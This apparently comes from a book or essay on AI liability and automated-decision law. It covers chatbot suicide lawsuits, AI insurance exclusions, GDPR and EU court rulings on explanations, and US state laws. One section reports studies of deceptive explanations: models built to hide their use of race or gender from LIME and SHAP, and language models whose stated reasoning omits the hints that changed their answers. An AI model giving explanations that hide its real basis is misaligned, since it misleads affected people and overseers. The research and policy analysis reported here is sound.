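In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on the companion app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined to hold at that stage that its output was speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, so no higher court will review her reasoning.

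The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. AB 316 does not bar this defense, which concerns causation and the user's own conduct. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November.

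In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and then himself in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened the son's delusions about her. Adams hadn't agreed to any terms of use, so OpenAI can't say that she misused its product. Rhode Island's bill was written for cases like hers, which resemble a pedestrian's claim against a carmaker.

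These families could sue partly because they had chat records showing what the software had said, sometimes over months. A court can't decide who is responsible if nobody knows that a machine was involved. Rules that require companies to keep reliable logs that the machine can't edit may therefore help victims as much as a change in the standard of liability.

### What insurers now exclude

Vladeck's scheme needs insurers who are willing to sell the policies. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains how insurers could improve safety by linking premiums to standards and certification, much as car insurers give discounts to careful drivers. It also suggests that compulsory insurance could guarantee victims a minimum level of protection.

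Many insurers are instead starting to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy doesn't cover injury, property damage or defamation caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of professional and management liability. If a bakery's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice about an allergy, the bakery's ordinary policy might not cover the claim.

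Insurance against AI harm is difficult to price, partly because nobody has decades of claims from which to estimate *p*, and partly because AI failures may happen together. If 100,000 cars each have an independent 1-in-200 chance of an accident, the insurer can expect about 500 claims a year and will almost always receive between 430 and 570. If all the cars run the same software and a faulty update reaches them overnight, the insurer could receive tens of thousands of claims in a week. It can't estimate a loss of that size from the average premium.

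Since 2025, the Canadian company Armilla has sold specialist insurance, backed by Lloyd's insurers, that pays when a chatbot or other AI tool performs badly. Armilla tests each tool before insuring it. This is close to the mechanism Tegmark described, because a tool that fails the test costs more to insure or gets no cover.

Compulsory insurance would extend this to companies that prefer not to examine their risks. It would also give insurers something like the power to license AI, because a company that couldn't buy a policy couldn't operate. That is acceptable for robotaxis, where insurers have useful data. It would be premature for the most powerful models, because insurers would have to price catastrophes that have never happened. A coverage limit low enough to be affordable would also cover only a fraction of the damage. Insurance premiums and court judgments can't replace rules that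 apply before harm occurs.

### The grades

| Idea | Position in the book | EU | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars that hold their own insurance | Tegmark leaves it open | Never tried | Enacted in part |
| Strict liability for whatever a machine does | Russell argues against it | Enacted in part | Enacted in part |
| Robots as "electronic persons" | Russell argues against it | Never tried | Rejected |

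Some US states have special insurance requirements for automated cars, and Tennessee counts the driving system as the driver, but a person or company still holds the policy. The EU's general duty to insure vehicles is much older than the idea of a car holding its own policy and doesn't provide for it.

The EU has only partly adopted strict liability, because its rules require a defect and cover only some kinds of damage, and the version that clearly includes software doesn't apply yet. American courts have long applied strict liability to defective products, but they are still working out whether a chatbot counts as a product. Legislators in the EU and the US have therefore kept strict liability, which Russell thought would fail, although no law goes as far as the version he criticised.

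Russell opposed the creation of electronic persons, and his view has prevailed. In the EU, the idea appeared only in a parliamentary resolution, which doesn't count as an attempt to make it law. No US state had a bill to create electronic persons, and Idaho, North Dakota and Utah rejected the idea by passing laws that forbid them.

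## Explanations and human judges for automated decisions

If the hiring program from Lyon wrongly rejects a job applicant, she usually can't claim compensation under the EU's new product liability rules. She may care more about learning why it rejected her and having a person review the decision. Tegmark discusses both remedies for defendants in court, and Russell discusses them for anyone subject to an automated decision.

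### Robojudges

Some scholars dream of automating courts, since a court takes in evidence and law and produces a decision. In chapter 3 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark writes that every copy of a robojudge would apply the same standard. Each pending case could also have its own copy for as long as it needed, which would make justice cheaper for people who can't afford many lawyers. His examples of poor human judgment include two all-white Mississippi juries that failed to convict Byron De La Beckwith of murdering the civil rights leader Medgar Evers. Another jury convicted him thirty years later on essentially the same physical evidence. Tegmark also cites a study in which Israeli judges refused parole in about 35 percent of cases right after breakfast and over 85 percent right before lunch. He rightly calls the study controversial, since critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who usually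 lose, tended to be heard last before a break.

Tegmark also has doubts. A robojudge could have bugs or be hacked, and a neural network's reasoning is hard to follow. He asks whether a convicted defendant deserves a fuller explanation than that a program trained on a lot of data reached this verdict. He also asks whether human judges should hear appeals from robojudges, or whether machines should have the final say even on death penalties. He leaves both questions open, though principle 8 of the Asilomar list answers the one about explanations.

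Russell is more hostile. On page 127 of *Human Compatible* he describes a scene from the film *Elysium* in which a robot parole officer extends a man's sentence and scolds him for not being deferential enough. Russell argues that giving machines this authority makes people second-class and takes away their part in decisions about their own lives. Even if the real decision-makers are the humans who designed the machine, they didn't think it worthwhile to weigh each person's circumstances, which suggests to Russell that they attach little value to other people's lives. Only a human decision would meet this objection, even if the machine were accurate and its explanation perfect.

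Russell writes that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, "explicitly forbids" such authority, but he quotes only its first paragraph and leaves out the exceptions in the second. He is more careful about explanations, noting that Article 14 requires only "meaningful information about the logic involved", although people often say the GDPR grants a general right to an explanation. In 2019 nobody knew how courts would enforce those words, and he thought a consumer might just receive a description of the learning algorithm. The EU's highest court has since ruled on the subject matter of both articles.

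### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

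The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) rejected that last argument and held that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

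The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if nobody complains. A machine alone may make a decision with serious effects on a person only in these cases:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with that person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in, and can give her own view and contest the result. Online lenders will often argue that one of these exceptions applies. Article 22 may therefore give people an appeal to a human more often than an initial human decision, which is close to the middle option Tegmark describes for robojudges. The article also does not apply if a bank employee actually considers the case.

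### What an explanation must contain

The case about explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company claimed trade secrecy, lost in court in October 2019, and disclosed nothing more. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it showed her indicated very good credit, contradicting the result the operator had acted on. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that CK had already received enough information.

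CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. It also included other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) takes a different approach. CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, on these terms:

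- The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used.
- It must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.
- For a credit profile, a national court may accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.
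- If the real assessment differed from the one the company showed her, the company has to explain the difference.
- A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was incompatible with the GDPR.

This largely answers Russell's question. A company that handed over only a description of its learning algorithm would break the law, since even the algorithm itself wouldn't be enough. Russell was writing about Article 14 and the judgment interprets Article 15, but the two use the same words and the Court reads them together. Enforcement is weaker, because CK waited more than five years between her first court victory and this ruling, and few people would pursue a claim over €10 a month for that long.

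### Article 86 and AI in European courts

The GDPR rights above apply only to decisions made by a machine alone, but Article 86 of the AI Act covers many cases where a human made the final decision. It lets a person ask whoever used a listed high-risk system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed fields include hiring, public benefits and consumer credit. Article 86 gives no right to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same explanation.

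The Act also lists systems that help judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts, but not software that only anonymises rulings or handles court administration. A recital adds that AI may support judges but the final decision must remain human. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties on their own, so this is not quite a ban on robojudges. A 2016 directive prohibits the police and criminal courts from making harmful decisions by machine alone, unless a law authorises it and guarantees human intervention. In theory, a member state could let a program decide small cases if people could then turn to a human. *Wired* reported in 2019 that Estonia was designing such a judge for small claims, but its justice ministry later denied this.

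The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027. Article 86 relies on the same rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so a rejected applicant probably can't use it before then. Until then, a court can also use a program to interpret the law without the testing and oversight that the Act will require. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict, based solely on a person's profile or personality traits, that they will commit a crime.

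### Colorado's law before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated decisions. Its AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess a system's impact, tell people about the system, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but complained of a "complex compliance regime". Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes how its start date was then delayed from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

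Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement after xAI sued, and a federal court ordered him not to enforce the act or any replacement passed that session until it had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the original had been "pretty aggressive". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, and cites the EU's agreement that month to delay its own AI Act as another sign of them.

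Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. From 1 January 2027 it will cover decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It will apply only if a program's output affected the outcome and was more than a minor factor. Companies must give notice in advance. After a refusal, they have 30 days to describe the decision and the program's role in plain language. The person can then have wrong data corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

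The bill defines human review strictly. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and know the main factors behind the program's output. A reviewer who defaults to that output doesn't meet the definition. But a company can argue that reviewing thousands of small refusals isn't commercially reasonable, and a person who is refused can't sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix any violation it can fix.

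Business and consumer groups are both unhappy with the attorney general's draft rules of 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses need at least twelve months after the final rules. Crenshaw also objects that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding. EPIC and two other consumer groups want stronger rules. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

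### California and narrower state laws

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The state's privacy agency wrote them under an existing privacy law. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, but only if a program replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company avoids them if an employee understands the program's output, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

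Where California's rules apply, people can ask how the program reached its result and can generally opt out of the decision. In many cases a company may refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. California therefore gives people more control over fully automated decisions than Colorado does, but Colorado's law also covers decisions in which a program ranks the candidates and a manager picks one. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a stricter bill to protect workers that would have stopped employers from relying solely on a program to discipline or dismiss someone.

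Some narrower laws are already in force. Since January 2025, California health insurers may not let AI refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and a doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. Minnesota's privacy law, which took effect in July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision, much as the EU's judges suggested in CK's case.

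American courts have used risk scores for years. Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its workings secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence but required warnings about the program's limits and held that a score may not determine a sentence. Loomis never learned how COMPAS weighed the information about him, so he got little more than the answer Tegmark thought inadequate.

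Since 2019, Idaho has let defendants see the data and calculations behind their own pretrial risk scores, and the tool's maker can't use trade secrecy to stop them. Since July 2025, Virginia has required the responsible official to make each decision on bail, sentencing or parole, and the official may not base it solely on an AI recommendation. California's court system required courts that allow generative AI to adopt policies on it by December 2025, but it issued only guidance for judges deciding cases.

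### A refused loan in Vienna, Denver and Los Angeles

Suppose a woman who earns 2,400 a month, in euros or dollars, applies to an online lender for a personal loan. The lender's program starts everyone at 400 points and adds 5 for each 100 of monthly income. It subtracts 60 for moving house in the past year and 30 for each missed payment, and it refuses anyone below 500. She moved in the spring and missed one phone bill, so she scores 400 + 120 − 60 − 30 = 430. The program refuses her without any employee looking at her application. The table shows her rights on 5 December 2026.

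| City | Reasons for the refusal | Review by a human |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | How the program used her data, if she asks | Yes, if she asks |
| Denver | The main reasons, under federal law | Not until January, and then only if commercially reasonable |
| Los Angeles | The main reasons, under federal law | No general right |

Since the 1970s, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused borrowers to specific reasons, such as too short a time at their current address, so Americans had this right long before the GDPR. Colorado will let a lender use a single notice if it satisfies both federal and state law.

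The applicant in Los Angeles will probably gain little in January. California's rules mention lending, but the privacy law behind them exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, including the data in most consumer loan applications. In Vienna, her position has recently improved. An EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, provides for an explanation and a human review whenever automated processing plays a part in a credit assessment, even if a bank employee approves the result.

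The lender could truthfully tell her that an income of 3,800 would have got her the loan, because 400 + 190 − 60 − 30 = 500. It could also truthfully say that she would have scored 520 if she had stayed at her old address and paid the phone bill. If she hears only about income, she can't object that moving house is weak evidence of whether she repays her debts. Anyone who can rerun the program can check either statement, but the lender chooses which one to make. The EU's requirement that she understand which data the program used makes this selection harder.

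### Whether explanations match the model

That program is simple enough to explain exactly. For a neural network, engineers often use a second program that changes the inputs slightly and estimates which factors mattered from the changes in the output. Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a company could manipulate two popular methods of this kind. They built models that used race or gender in decisions about real people but not in the artificial cases that the methods generate. The resulting explanations often listed harmless factors instead.

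Language models can give false explanations even if nobody intends to cheat. Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, but a lender that asks a language model to explain its own refusals still needs an independent check of those explanations. A plausible but false explanation would not meet the EU's requirement to describe what the company "actually applied", and the customer would rarely be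 able to tell that it was false.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) suggests avoiding the problem by using models that people can read. She reports that a few rules about age, sex and past offences predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS. If so, a court loses little accuracy by refusing to use a secret program, and Tegmark's trade-off between performance and clarity is less severe for this kind of decision than he feared.

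### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The agency later reviewed about 40,000 accusations that the program had made alone and found 85 percent of them wrong. Even among roughly 22,600 other cases in which a person had taken some part, 44 percent were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap.

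Reviewers do better when they have their own information. At a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had heard the calls and could look up the families' records.

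But reviewers can introduce their own errors. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges in Kentucky overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them. He warns that the promise of human review can make a bad program look acceptable. A judge's signature doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In July 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings, and both later told the Senate that their staff had used AI in drafting them.

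Colorado's requirement that reviewers consider primary evidence fits these findings better than a right to human intervention alone, but it will help only if companies give reviewers enough time to read that evidence. Russell's argument about dignity doesn't depend on accuracy, but it does little to justify having a reviewer who approves a refusal every thirty seconds, because that reviewer isn't weighing anyone's circumstances either.

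### The grades

| Idea | EU | US states |
|---|---|---|
| No decision with serious effects on a person by machine alone | Enacted | Enacted in part |
| Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Enacted | Enacted in part |
| Judicial use of AI needs an explanation that a human authority can audit | Enacted in part | Enacted in part |
| Machines as judges, with or without appeal to a human | Never tried | Rejected |

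The EU earns its two top grades for rules that Russell reported as existing law, and the Court of Justice has made both stronger than he expected. The state laws on these points cover only particular fields or have not yet taken effect, and federal credit law doesn't count towards the states' grade.

The EU falls short on AI in courts because its high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, while Idaho's law covers only pretrial scores. No draft EU law has proposed machine judges. Virginia rejected them for criminal cases by requiring a human to make the decision.
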